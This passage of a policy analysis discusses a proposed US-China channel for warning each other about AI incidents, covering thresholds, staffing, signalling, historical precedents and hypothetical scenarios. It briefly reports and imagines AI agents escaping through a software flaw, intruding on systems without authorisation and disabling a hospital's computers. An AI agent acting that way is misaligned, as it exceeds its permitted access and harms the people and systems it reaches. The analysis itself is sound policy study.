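Paul Triolo's threshold is the easiest to meet. He told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would count if it crossed the Pacific, and so would an intrusion like the one in Australia. If agents often access systems without permission, many trivial accidents would also count.

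Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh set a similar threshold, defining an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which needs an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance.

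Neither OpenAI incident would clearly have passed these two tests. This is a weakness in the tests, because an intrusion that does little damage can still look like espionage or preparation for an attack. According to EconoTimes, LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A better test would be whether the other government would suspect an attack if it discovered the intrusion itself. Any unexplained access to a government database or a power grid would then warrant a notice, even if it did no damage.

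Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Karson and Koh would keep attacks clearly attributed to a state out of the channel and leave them to other mechanisms. Both distinctions are useful later, but in the first hours the sender may not know whether a criminal, a foreign agency or a faulty test caused the incident. If the sender had to find out first, the warning would come too late.

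Sisson also thinks both leaders should be told quickly if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Karson and Koh would also vary the procedure with the type of incident, using three tiers. With at least two levels, technical staff could handle incidents that met only the lower threshold, without alerting a president to every stray AI agent.

### Who would staff the line

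Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing testing institutes or in new regulatory bodies. He says both governments would have to require big AI companies to report serious incidents before these staff could do much.

Karson and Koh propose that the State Department lead on the American side with support from CAISI, perhaps in a new centre with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead so that warnings reached technical experts immediately. They want civilian hosts because they think military institutions are more likely to stop answering when relations worsen.

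Unlike CAISI, the State Department already knows how to run a duty office. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people, because the 168 hours in a week are more than four people can cover at 40 hours each, and staff also take holidays and fall ill. Putting a duty officer and a technical specialist on every shift would therefore take ten or more people, some of whom should read Chinese. CAISI's annual budget is $15 million, according to Delo, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

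CAISI could keep its specialists on call at home instead, but the time difference would be awkward. Many of the companies work in San Francisco, and 6 p.m. there on a July evening is 9 p.m. in Washington and 9 a.m. the next day in Beijing. A company that reports at the end of its working day would reach an American agency at night, as Chinese officials were starting work.

A State Department host would also need a mandate from Bessent, who leads the dialogue where the governments would presumably write the channel's rules. The department isn't neutral on technology either, since it helped draft the November chip restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Neutrality matters less for sending standard notices than for negotiating.

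In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose putting the incident procedures inside a standing dialogue modelled on the maritime talks between the U.S. and Chinese navies. The two sides would also use the dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. Industry representatives would sit in some working groups, which could speed up reporting because the staff on call would already know whom to ask at each company.

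The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has a project called CATALINK, which aims to build a resilient communications system for preventing conflicts. Resilience would be useful here because agents loose in government networks might also disrupt the line governments would use to discuss them.

### False alarms, silence and exposed weaknesses

A low threshold would produce false alarms. If Washington sent weekly notices about agents that turned out to have visited harmless websites, Chinese duty officers would learn to ignore them. A single alarming message could do harm faster if it led China to disconnect a network or put forces on alert over what was really a company's test traffic. Senders can reduce the danger by stating how sure they are and sending a correction as soon as they learn more. The reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose would also help,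 since the two sides could raise the threshold if most notices had been worthless.

Silence may be the worse problem, because once the two governments have promised to warn each other, a missing warning looks suspicious. If China found American AI agents in a ministry's computers and had received no warning, it might conclude that Washington was hiding an operation, when in fact no company had told Washington about the agents.

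The recipient can also fail to respond. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the leaders' line between Beijing and Washington went unanswered in 1999 and 2001, as did later military calls. If the recipient had to acknowledge a warning within an hour, even a reply that said only "received, no information yet" would show that somebody was dealing with the matter. But War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification, so either side could still fail to reply in time.

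Warnings can also reveal software flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that had no fix. If Washington described such a flaw to Beijing before the software's maker had repaired it, Chinese hackers could use it against everyone else who ran the same program. China requires makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and American researchers have found that China's intelligence service sees those reports. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, so Chinese officials would have the same worry about warning Washington. Even a vague warning reveals that a company has a model capable of finding such flaws. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

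A vague warning, however, is hard to believe. Exact times, network addresses and stolen passwords let a victim check a message against its own records without trusting the sender. Cancelled passwords may be the safest of these to share, because they are useless to anyone else. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they were dealing with the same attack by comparing credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. Two governments could do the same. A match would show Beijing that the warning was about the right intrusion, but an attacker would have the same list, so Beijing would still have to decide whether the Americans had intended the intrusion.

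## What the choice of lead body signals about civilian control

Foreign officials will notice which body leads the dialogue. Asia Society expects each government's choice of host to be "a signal of how it conceptualizes the problem". Karson and Koh worried that military hosts would stop answering, but the signalling argument implies that even a defence ministry that always answered would give the wrong impression by leading the dialogue.

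### Command of the army and direction of AI

Choosing a defence ministry to lead the talks would reveal little about whether civilians command the armed forces. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, is a civilian, so American generals would remain under civilian control if he led the talks. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, is an admiral, but he doesn't command China's forces.

It is harder to tell from abroad whether civilians direct AI development. Private companies build most of the leading models in both countries, and foreign officials have to guess how far the armed forces influence those companies. Those officials might treat the other country's choice of lead body as a clue.

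Allies, companies and voters would also watch which body leads the talks. Allies who build weapons with the United States would want to know whether the talks covered joint systems, and some might move their own AI contacts to their defence ministries to match an American defence lead. A company that sells models to hospitals and foreign banks may not want its incident reports to pass through the Pentagon, and some of its engineers may have joined on the understanding that they wouldn't work on weapons. Voters might be reassured if a defence official led talks on autonomous drones but alarmed if one led talks on chatbots. These are conjectures based on what each group has at stake.

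### Two opposite readings

The argument against a defence lead is that if the Pentagon spoke for the United States on AI, Chinese officials would infer that Washington regards AI as a weapon, because defence ministries deal with weapons and adversaries. They would also infer that the private laboratories that make the technology serve the military. Beijing might then bring its own companies closer to its armed forces, and it would be more likely to mistake an American company's accident for a military operation.

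The second step is weaker than the first, because a government can worry about a product's military uses without controlling the firm that makes it. But an official who already suspects the laboratories may overlook this distinction.

The opposing argument is that the armed forces buy and operate autonomous weapons, so a promise about those weapons is hard to believe unless the armed forces help make it. American and Soviet negotiators met a version of this problem at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in Helsinki in 1969. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation, which included Colonel General Nikolai Ogarkov of the general staff. American participants later recalled that Ogarkov asked them not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues. Semenov could hardly have vouched for weapons whose details were meant to be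 kept from him. Ogarkov's presence gave the Americans some reason to think that the general staff understood what the delegation was agreeing to, even though a diplomat led it.

The published lists of participants in the Shenzhen summit show no counterpart to Ogarkov. 聯合新聞網 lists the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury among the Americans with Trump, and He Lifeng, Wang Yi, the finance minister and the head of the planning commission among the Chinese participants. It mentions no defence official from either country, though the lists may be incomplete. Trump and Xi command their armed forces, so the understanding had authority without a general present, but the people who would have to turn it into orders apparently did not attend.

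Seven weeks earlier, Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The plan doesn't contradict the understanding, because a person could still approve every major operation the command carried out. A Chinese officer would probably want to hear that from Hegseth, since Bessent has no authority over the command.

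### When an appointment carries information

Governments like to appear restrained, so a rival should discount any gesture that an unrestrained government could make just as easily. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a gesture harder to fake, and so more informative. A leader who sinks costs spends money in advance that he can't recover, for example by mobilising troops. A leader who ties his hands ensures that he will suffer later if he breaks his word, usually because his own public would punish him. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its commitments abroad believable.

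Fearon was mainly interested in threats and commitments to fight, but the reasoning also applies to promises of restraint. Suppose a government gains B if its rival believes it will limit military AI, and must give up S to make a gesture if it is sincere, or I if it is insincere. The gesture distinguishes the two only if S < B < I, so that only a sincere government finds it worth making. The amounts can differ because an insincere government would be giving up weapons it wants to use. If both would give up the same amount, the gesture is informative only if the sincere government values being believed more than the insincere one does.

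Naming a civilian to lead the dialogue does not show that a government intends to keep military AI under civilian control. A US president can make the appointment without changing the Pentagon's budget, its programmes or its freedom to use them. A president who planned to let software choose targets could appoint the treasury secretary as easily as one who planned to forbid it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of sincere governments and 85 per cent of insincere ones would name a civilian. An observer who initially thought sincerity and insincerity equally likely should then put the chance of sincerity at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 51 per cent, so the appointment is almost no evidence of sincerity.

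The president might also sign a public order giving the civilian lead authority over military systems. The Department of War would have to hand over a list of its autonomous weapons, and it could not field a new one until the lead certified that a person would approve each major action. Programmes would be delayed while they waited for certificates, and officers would spend months compiling the list. A president who intended to use such weapons freely would lose some of them or have to revoke the order in public. If 40 per cent of sincere governments and 5 per cent of insincere ones would sign, the same observer should raise their estimate that the government is sincere from 50 to 89 per cent.

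The delays in this example are sunk costs. The order also ties the president's hands, because senators, companies and Beijing would notice if he revoked it. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, finds that military mobilisation also both sinks costs and ties hands, and that a leader can then sometimes bluff, which doesn't happen in Fearon's simpler models. A president might likewise sign the order and keep secret exceptions to it.

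Congress could constrain the president more tightly by passing a law, which he can't revoke on his own. Frudd mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgment and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither has passed, but either one, if enacted, would be stronger evidence of American restraint than anything about Bessent's job.

The order in the example would move power from one civilian, Hegseth, to another, Bessent, so it would not strengthen civilian command of the armed forces. Beijing would learn something from the order's limits on weapons, but it would learn as much if Hegseth issued them himself.

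Xi would find it harder to tie his hands, because China has no legislative opposition or free press to punish him for going back on his word. If Xi gave He Lifeng a say over military systems, American officials would probably look for a sunk cost that showed he meant it, such as a cancelled programme they could observe.

A promise also has to be clear before anyone can punish a leader for breaking it. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. An American critic would now struggle to show that Trump had broken the understanding.

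Smaller gestures may still have some value. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's: instalment costs, which a government continues to incur over time, and reducible costs, part of which it can recover by following through. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made signals more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs also did so when they were low. The Treasury could hire AI specialists and Chinese translators for the dialogue, a reducible cost because the expense would be wasted if the talks lapsed but useful if they continued. Hiring them would be a modest sign that Washington expected the talks to last, and would reveal nothing about American weapons.

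### What each side already believes

The other side will weigh what an appointment conveys against everything else it knows. In March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin objected to using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* also quotes his warning against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies.

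American officials have encouraged the suspicion. On 23 September, hours before Xi was due to arrive in the United States, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that the department had "a great relationship with our frontier labs". He wanted to use their commercial dominance for military objectives, and said that up to two million people a week were using the department's AI platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A Chinese official who read this could conclude that the laboratories work with the armed forces even if the Pentagon did not lead the AI talks.

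A Treasury lead does little to change that impression. In May, Bessent called Google, OpenAI and Anthropic "very good partners" of the government, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He was discussing bank security, but in November he spoke of the laboratories as part of the country's defence.

Still, if the Pentagon had to demand unrestricted access, the companies were presumably restricting it, which an arm of the military would not do. Working with the armed forces is also different from taking direction from them. Jiang's ministry has its own reasons to ignore these distinctions.

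American suspicion centres on civil-military fusion, China's policy of moving technology and expertise between civilian organisations and the armed forces. A related fear motivated the chip controls that Chhabra helped develop. Asia Society describes "rapid response groups" set up in 2018 under the Central Military Commission. These groups look for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an and connect them to military users. At least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*.

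An American official who knows this has little reason to treat He Lifeng's civilian post as evidence that Chinese AI is civilian. The planning commission, which Sheehan considers a logical lead, itself works on civil-military fusion, according to Asia Society.

The boundary can also fail without any decision by the company. A Reuters investigation found that Chinese military researchers had used American models to train their own military systems, according to Știrile ProTV's *Donald Trump și Xi Jinping se întâlnesc pentru a discuta despre securitatea*. An American developer could therefore refuse all military work at home while a foreign army uses its models.

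### How people read the choices already made

A senior American official told Axios that Bessent's part in the AI talks made sense because he and Greer were already prominent in relations with China, according to TRT Haber's *ABD, Çin ile yapay zekanın "ortak risklerini" görüşmeye açık olduğunu açıkladı*. If Bessent got the job because he was already dealing with He Lifeng, Beijing can't infer much from his selection about American views of AI.

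Others saw a lack of expertise. People familiar with the September proposal told Politico that the incident channel was basically Bessent and He Lifeng, with no formal body of experts behind it. One of them dismissed it as nonsense from a technical standpoint, according to 世界新聞網's *川習會前美拋AI通報機制* (2026). The Fudan analysts took the choice as a sign of more talk about export controls.

Ryan Hass, a former US official, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in a conversation published by Brookings. He blamed poor diplomatic preparation and did not mention the choice of lead body.

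None of these comments treats the choice of lead body as evidence of civilian or military control over AI. But they come mostly from Americans and academics, and the private views of Chinese officials would matter more.

One public Chinese statement counts against the idea that a defence channel would alarm Beijing. On 16 September, four days before the New York talks, Dong Jun urged countries to "actively engage in security dialogues" on AI and other subjects, according to Business Standard. He was speaking at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing that Cynthia Carras attended for the Pentagon. He was addressing many countries and did not propose that defence ministries lead the US-China dialogue, but he evidently thought AI was a proper subject for defence officials.

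Bessent's announcement of the Shenzhen understanding is the best available test of the opposite argument, that people discount military promises when civilians make them. VOA asked Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council about the announcement. He agreed that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and he wanted research on how AI errors might start or prolong a war. VOA does not quote him on whether a finance minister was the right person to announce the understanding.

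Xi's words in Shenzhen may not have been a new concession on weapons, because he had already called for human control of AI at the White House on 24 September, according to Xinhua. In March, Jiang Bin had said that relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", which goes further than either of Xinhua's summit accounts. China gave up nothing by saying this either, but the statement at least came from the defence ministry.

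It is conjecture that Beijing would have taken a Pentagon lead as proof that Washington sees AI as a weapon, or that Chinese officials discount the Shenzhen understanding because Bessent announced it. The second claim seems more plausible to the extent that Chinese officers would need details that Bessent could not supply.

### What an arms control lead would signal

Arms control officials usually work for a foreign ministry, so choosing them would not put the armed forces in charge, though their title would still associate AI with weapons. Choosing them also suggests that the government wants both sides to accept limits and let the other check them, whereas a defence lead suggests that each side means to keep and use military AI and wants to avoid accidents with it.

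Chinese officials might welcome the equality this implies, or they might suspect that limits on AI were meant to keep China behind, since Bessent says that the United States is ahead. China has long refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons while its own arsenal is much smaller. If China chose its arms control department to lead, American officials would find the choice hard to interpret, because that department already coordinates AI policy within the foreign ministry and might have been chosen for that reason alone.

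Developers would worry about limits on their products. But Asia Society thinks the June 2026 order already moves American policy towards an arms control model, because the government is starting to treat some advanced models less like commercial software. Companies could draw the same conclusion from the order, whichever body leads the talks.

Choosing an arms control official to lead the talks would also hurt Trump politically at home. Stanley has already used the phrase "unilateral disarmament" against calls to slow AI development, and critics could easily use it against the talks. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News he wanted moderate safety rules but none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". By Fearon's reasoning, the political damage would make this appointment a somewhat stronger sign of interest in limits than choosing a finance minister, since a president with no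 such interest would have little reason to accept it.

It is less certain what Beijing would learn from the choice of lead body. According to Știrile ProTV, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, has called for guidance that keeps people involved in decisions about nuclear and other weapons, but has also said that the United States can't slow its innovators. An American arms control official could negotiate on those weapons alone. The Chinese side might still expect limits on AI models, so the Americans would have to rule out such limits before the first meeting.

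## Dividing the work among several channels

If one body leads the whole dialogue, its weaknesses affect every subject. A government could instead divide the work among a political lead, technical working groups, a military line and a permanently staffed desk for alerts. Several authors have proposed versions of this arrangement, though they disagree about how much of it the United States and China should build and how soon.

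### Versions of the proposal

Asia Society expects a layered arrangement rather than a single treaty or a purely technical exchange, and thinks it would take at least one to two years to emerge. Expert bodies would evaluate models under the supervision of national-security and diplomatic institutions. The governments would also agree on narrow confidence-building measures, which make each side's behaviour easier for the other to predict. These would start with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, and would extend to loss of control or AI systems that improve themselves only in the most optimistic case.

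This is more a forecast than a design, and it doesn't assign an office to each layer. But Asia Society would like a White House official who could call on every agency and also deal with industry. David Sacks held the closest existing job until he left in March 2026.

Godek and Elmgren have a more definite plan, in which each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group. Its subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry, and both civilian and military cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels, including the maritime talks and the Defense Telephone Link, would deal with military AI "in the physical world", which presumably means drones and uncrewed ships.

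Karson and Koh, writing for the same think tank, focus on the alert desk, which they would put inside the dialogue or next to it and limit to technical facts about incidents. Its staff would not discuss blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI governance. Lawfare has published an argument for a higher-level channel, an AI hotline between the two states' leaders.

MacCarthy and Schonander think it is too early for a crisis mechanism. But a divided arrangement could start almost as small as they would like, with one technical group and a desk that only passes on facts.

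### The US-Russian cyber arrangement of 2013

The United States and Russia have already tried something similar for cyber incidents. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three links, which The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would regularly exchange technical signs of malicious software that seemed to come from each other's territory. The American team belonged to the Department of Homeland Security.
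- The nuclear risk reduction centres, which already had duty officers around the clock, would carry formal questions about serious cyber incidents.
- The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a secure voice line for a crisis.

The governments also created a working group to study new threats and propose joint measures. It first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*.

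The test came in 2016, when Russia interfered in the American presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee counts at least five American warnings to Moscow, most of which went through other channels. On 4 August CIA Director John Brennan raised the matter with the head of Russia's security service, during a call scheduled to discuss Syria and counterterrorism. Secretary of State John Kerry raised it with Russia's foreign minister. Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China on 5 September, with only interpreters present. On 7 October Susan Rice, his national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin.

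Washington first used the cyber link between the risk reduction centres on 31 October, 88 days after Brennan's call and eight days before the election. It sent an email, which NBC Philadelphia quotes as saying that international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applies in cyberspace. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, later described the system as an ordinary telephone line for heads of state, a claim VOA rated false.

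The Senate committee knows of eight messages, four from each side. Only three had any substance. The Americans sent a warning and then more technical information. The Russians denied any connection with the activity and said they had been victims of some of it too.

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the activity against election systems "seemed to have curtailed", according to CyberScoop. Little of this apparent decline can be attributed to the link, because Obama had already warned Putin in person and the US government had publicly accused Russia on 7 October. According to Lawfare, the warnings also came too late to stop the leaks of stolen emails, which had been going on for months.

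Most of the delay occurred before anyone sent a message, because American officials wanted to be sure of their evidence. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, told the committee that intelligence agencies often take a long time to agree on how confidently they can name a culprit. An AI desk that had to name a culprit before sending a message would be just as slow.

Rice told the committee that one reason for using the link was to answer Russian officials' frequent complaint that Washington wasn't using the standard official channels. The Americans considered their warning delivered when Obama spoke to Putin in September. Once two governments have an official channel, the recipient can apparently treat a warning sent another way as less than official.

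The cyber talks then froze during Donald Trump's first term, the Russian analyst Shakirov writes in *Mutual Warning*. Joe Biden and Putin revived them in June 2021 with a new working group under the two countries' security councils. The Americans mainly wanted Russia to act against ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data and demand payment. The Russians wanted broader talks that included attacks against military command systems.

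The group still produced results. The computer emergency teams resumed contact, according to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*. In January 2022, Russia acted on an American request and arrested 14 people connected with the ransomware gang REvil.

Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Oleg Khramov, the working group's Russian head, said the United States left the group in March (TASS, *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*). That April, he told an interviewer that Washington was closing the cybersecurity channel (TASS, *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). In 2025 he said that cooperation could resume if the Americans wanted it (Interfax, *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington*).

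Shakirov describes the closed channel as the one the two governments created in 2021. It is unclear whether the 2013 cyber links still work, but the risk reduction centres do, since they carried Russia's missile notice in November 2024. The duty officers therefore outlasted two rounds of political talks on cyber threats, probably because both governments also needed them for other purposes.

### The Strategic Security Dialogue

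The United States and China once tried to deal with the division between civilians and soldiers by including both in the same talks. In early 2011 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a joint civilian-military dialogue on nuclear weapons, missile defence, space and cyber operations, according to Pacific Forum (2011).

The Strategic Security Dialogue first met that May in Washington as part of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the larger yearly meeting that had grown out of Henry Paulson's economic talks. The World and Japan Database's *China-U.S. Strategic and Economic Dialogue 2011 Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2011) lists the participants. Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg attended with the Pentagon's policy chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of American forces in the Pacific. China sent Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Zhijun and General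 Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff.

Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said in a speech that the officers and civilians would discuss how to reduce "misunderstanding and miscalculation" (The World and Japan Database, 2011). Ma's presence made that more plausible because he came from the staff that planned Chinese operations, not from the defence ministry. Diplomats chaired the later meetings and brought senior officers with them. For example, Deputy Secretary of State William Burns and Zhang co-chaired the second round, and Ma attended again (The World and Japan Database, 2012).

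The dialogue's early results were modest. The Chinese scholar Wang (2011), in *Building the Sino-U.S. Bridge*, credits the first meeting with new consultations on the Asia-Pacific region and a U.S. visit by the head of the PLA's general staff. In January 2016, officials discussed maritime issues and North Korea's recent nuclear test, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary Blinken's Trip to China* (2016).

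They met twice more that year, in May and June. The official summary of the May meeting, in USC's database of US-China exchanges, describes the discussions as "candid" and "constructive" but mentions only maritime issues. Pacific Forum found little reporting on either meeting and thought the officials had probably also discussed Korea, nuclear weapons, cyber and space security, and missile defence. These accounts leave it unclear whether the officers discussed details that the diplomats could not have handled alone.

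The June 2016 meeting was the sixth full round and seems to have been the last. In April 2017 Trump and Xi Jinping replaced the larger Strategic and Economic Dialogue with four new dialogues. One, the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, raised the same civilian-military format to cabinet level. It met in June 2017 and November 2018, then lapsed as relations worsened. The smaller dialogue most likely ended because it was part of the larger one, which the new president no longer wanted.

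China left the Strategic Security Dialogue's joint group on cybersecurity in 2014, but the rest of the dialogue continued. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command announced that civilian and military officials would meet for the dialogue's fifth round in June 2015.

### A single lead and a divided arrangement compared

For the United States and China, a divided arrangement could keep Bessent and He Lifeng as political leads. Technical groups would pair CAISI with China's standards committee TC260, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the Chinese emergency centre CNCERT. The military line would run between the Pentagon and the Central Military Commission. The State Department and the Cyberspace Administration would staff the alert desks. The comparison below assumes this version. In the middle column, one agency on each side does everything, borrowing specialists as needed.

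| Test | Single lead | Divided arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in an urgent incident | Mixed: a defence ministry is awake at all hours but has to ask civilians what happened, and a treasury has no duty office | Good for the first notice, because the desk can send facts at once; a full answer still waits for the slowest agency |
| Breadth of topics | Limited: the lead knows its own field and may not notice when it needs help with another | Wide: each group has its own subject, though no Chinese agency clearly owns biological risk |
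| Signal about civilian control | Easy to misread: observers have only one agency to judge by | Less misleading: a civilian desk reports a company's accident and officers discuss weapons |
| Technical knowledge | Weak, unless the lead is a testing institute: borrowed experts may change from meeting to meeting | Good: the same specialists meet regularly and learn each other's terms |
| Authority to commit the government | Clear within the lead's own field: one official answers for the result | Weaker: a group can agree on something that its government never carries out |
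| Survival when relations worsen | Poor: if the lead stops talking, everything stops | Uncertain: some channels may survive, but one government can close several at once |

Dividing the work does better on most of the tests, but a single lead has more authority, which is a serious advantage because warnings and promises achieve little if nobody has to act on them. The three hypothetical incidents below give some idea of how much that authority would matter.

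### An escaped agent disables a hospital

At 2 a.m., the computers that manage medicines at a hospital in Chengdu stop working. An AI agent from an American company has got into them, and the company doesn't know yet.

The hospital reports the failure to the Chinese authorities, and CNCERT traces the traffic to servers in the United States. The Cyberspace Administration's desk then contacts the State Department's desk, where it is early afternoon, and starts by asking whether the Americans know what is going on.

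The State Department then tells CAISI and CISA. CAISI asks the companies it works with to check their agents, and CISA helps CNCERT get the hospital running again. The American desk also asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies whether they have an operation in that network. Both desks inform their political leads, because only Bessent, the White House or Trump could approve an assurance that the United States did not intend the attack.

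The arrangement could fail at the first American step, since CAISI can't compel the companies to investigate. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Even if a company found the cause quickly, its chief executive might call Bessent, whom he knows, instead of the duty officer. The State Department could then honestly tell Beijing that it had no information while the Treasury already knew the cause. If Chinese officials found out later, they would probably think the State Department had lied.

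### A drone group approaches Chinese ships

If a group of uncrewed American patrol boats in the South China Sea stopped obeying its operators and headed for two Chinese destroyers, the nearest American crew would first call the destroyers by ordinary ship-to-ship radio. The crew would explain that the boats had malfunctioned and say whether they were armed. No office in either capital could act quickly enough to help in the first few minutes.

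US Indo-Pacific Command then contacts China's Southern Theater Command, and the Pentagon asks for a crisis call on the Defense Telephone Link. The Pentagon also informs the White House, Bessent and the State Department's desk. The desk should send nothing unless the Pentagon asks it to. If diplomats reported a malfunction while officers were still calling the boats' movements an exercise, the Chinese captains wouldn't know which account to believe.

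The most useful message might be a promise that the United States will not treat it as an attack if the destroyers fire on the boats. A ship's captain has no authority to promise that, so the defence secretary or the president would have to approve the message before the boats left port. The two navies could then include it in their rules for encounters.

The Chinese theatre commander might also need permission to take the call, and the link's rules allow 24 hours for a reply even in a crisis. If the boats were Chinese, their operators might be reluctant to admit over an open radio channel that they had lost control of them. An American who then phoned China's defence ministry would reach people who don't command the boats.

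### A released model helps someone make a pathogen

A Chinese company publishes a model that anyone can download. Three weeks later, testers at CAISI find that it can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. Nobody is known to have used it for this, so the two governments have days rather than minutes to respond.

CAISI first asks American health and security agencies to confirm the finding. It then contacts its Chinese counterparts in the technical group, who can download the model and test it themselves. This avoids the usual argument over access to the other side's models. The State Department's desk sends a short formal notice that gives the model's name, version and kind of danger but omits the questions that produced the instructions.

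The Chinese testers would next tell the Cyberspace Administration, since it can press the company to withdraw the model. Both governments would ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove their copies. They would also have to warn health agencies and companies that make synthetic DNA, because people who had already downloaded the model would keep it.

Each side may find it hard to verify the other's result, because the testers would need to compare the dangerous questions and answers, and their security agencies might forbid it. The notice could also circulate among Chinese ministries for weeks, because no Chinese agency is clearly responsible for biological risk.

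Beijing might also suspect a commercial motive. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see American pressure on its open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. A technical finding from CAISI would look less like a trade measure than a warning from Bessent would, though CAISI's parent department administers the chip controls.

### Costs and replies

The most obvious risk is contradictory messages, which could occur in both the hospital and the drone cases. Governments can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand who may say what. The desk would report facts about the incident, officers would describe what their forces were doing, and the political lead would speak about intentions. Putting the same incident number on every message would also help the recipient match them. A president could still announce his own explanation on social media.

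Agencies may also raise issues in whichever forum is most receptive. Chinese officials who made no progress with Bessent on chips could raise the subject with CAISI, whose staff would have less practice at refusing. In Washington, the National Cyber Director's office already wants a bigger role and might start its own talks. Written mandates would help, since a group's chair could cite the list of agreed topics when declining to discuss anything else. But several agencies would have to agree on each mandate, and they have had trouble agreeing on a military memorandum this autumn.

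When the work is divided, each agency can blame another if a warning is lost. Dividing the work also doesn't close the gap between expertise and authority, because a working group can have as little power as an institute. The coordinator that Asia Society wants, or the representatives that Godek and Elmgren propose, would make one person in each government responsible for all the work. A new president could abolish such a post, as happened to the State Department's envoy for emerging technology, so the alert desk would be safer in a permanent office that didn't depend on the coordinator's job.

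The hardest drawback to avoid is that suspending one channel may stop others from working. A former US diplomat writing in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls that political crises have ended many dialogues between the United States and China. Karson and Koh argue that the loss of other military talks in 2022 also made the Defense Telephone Link unusable.

Suppose two states have three channels (a technical group, a military line and an alert desk), and a crisis has a 30 per cent chance of closing each one, independently of the others. All three would close in only about 3 per cent of crises (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but at least one would close in about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Adding channels therefore helps if one can stand in for another, but hurts if an incident needs all of them. The hospital case needs at least the desk and an answer from the Pentagon. In practice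 the closures wouldn't be independent, because the same leaders in Beijing or Washington would decide on each of them.

There is some reason to think that governments can limit the damage. The Strategic Security Dialogue continued after losing its cyber group, and the risk reduction centres kept working after the US-Russian cyber talks ended. Both governments also used the centres for routine business, which closing them would have disrupted. An AI desk could have similar uses if it exchanged daily test messages and minor notices.

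Karson and Koh leave open whether the desk should sit inside the AI dialogue or alongside it. The fate of the Strategic Security Dialogue is an argument for putting it alongside, under its own agreement, so that the desk would not close automatically if either government left the talks or replaced them.
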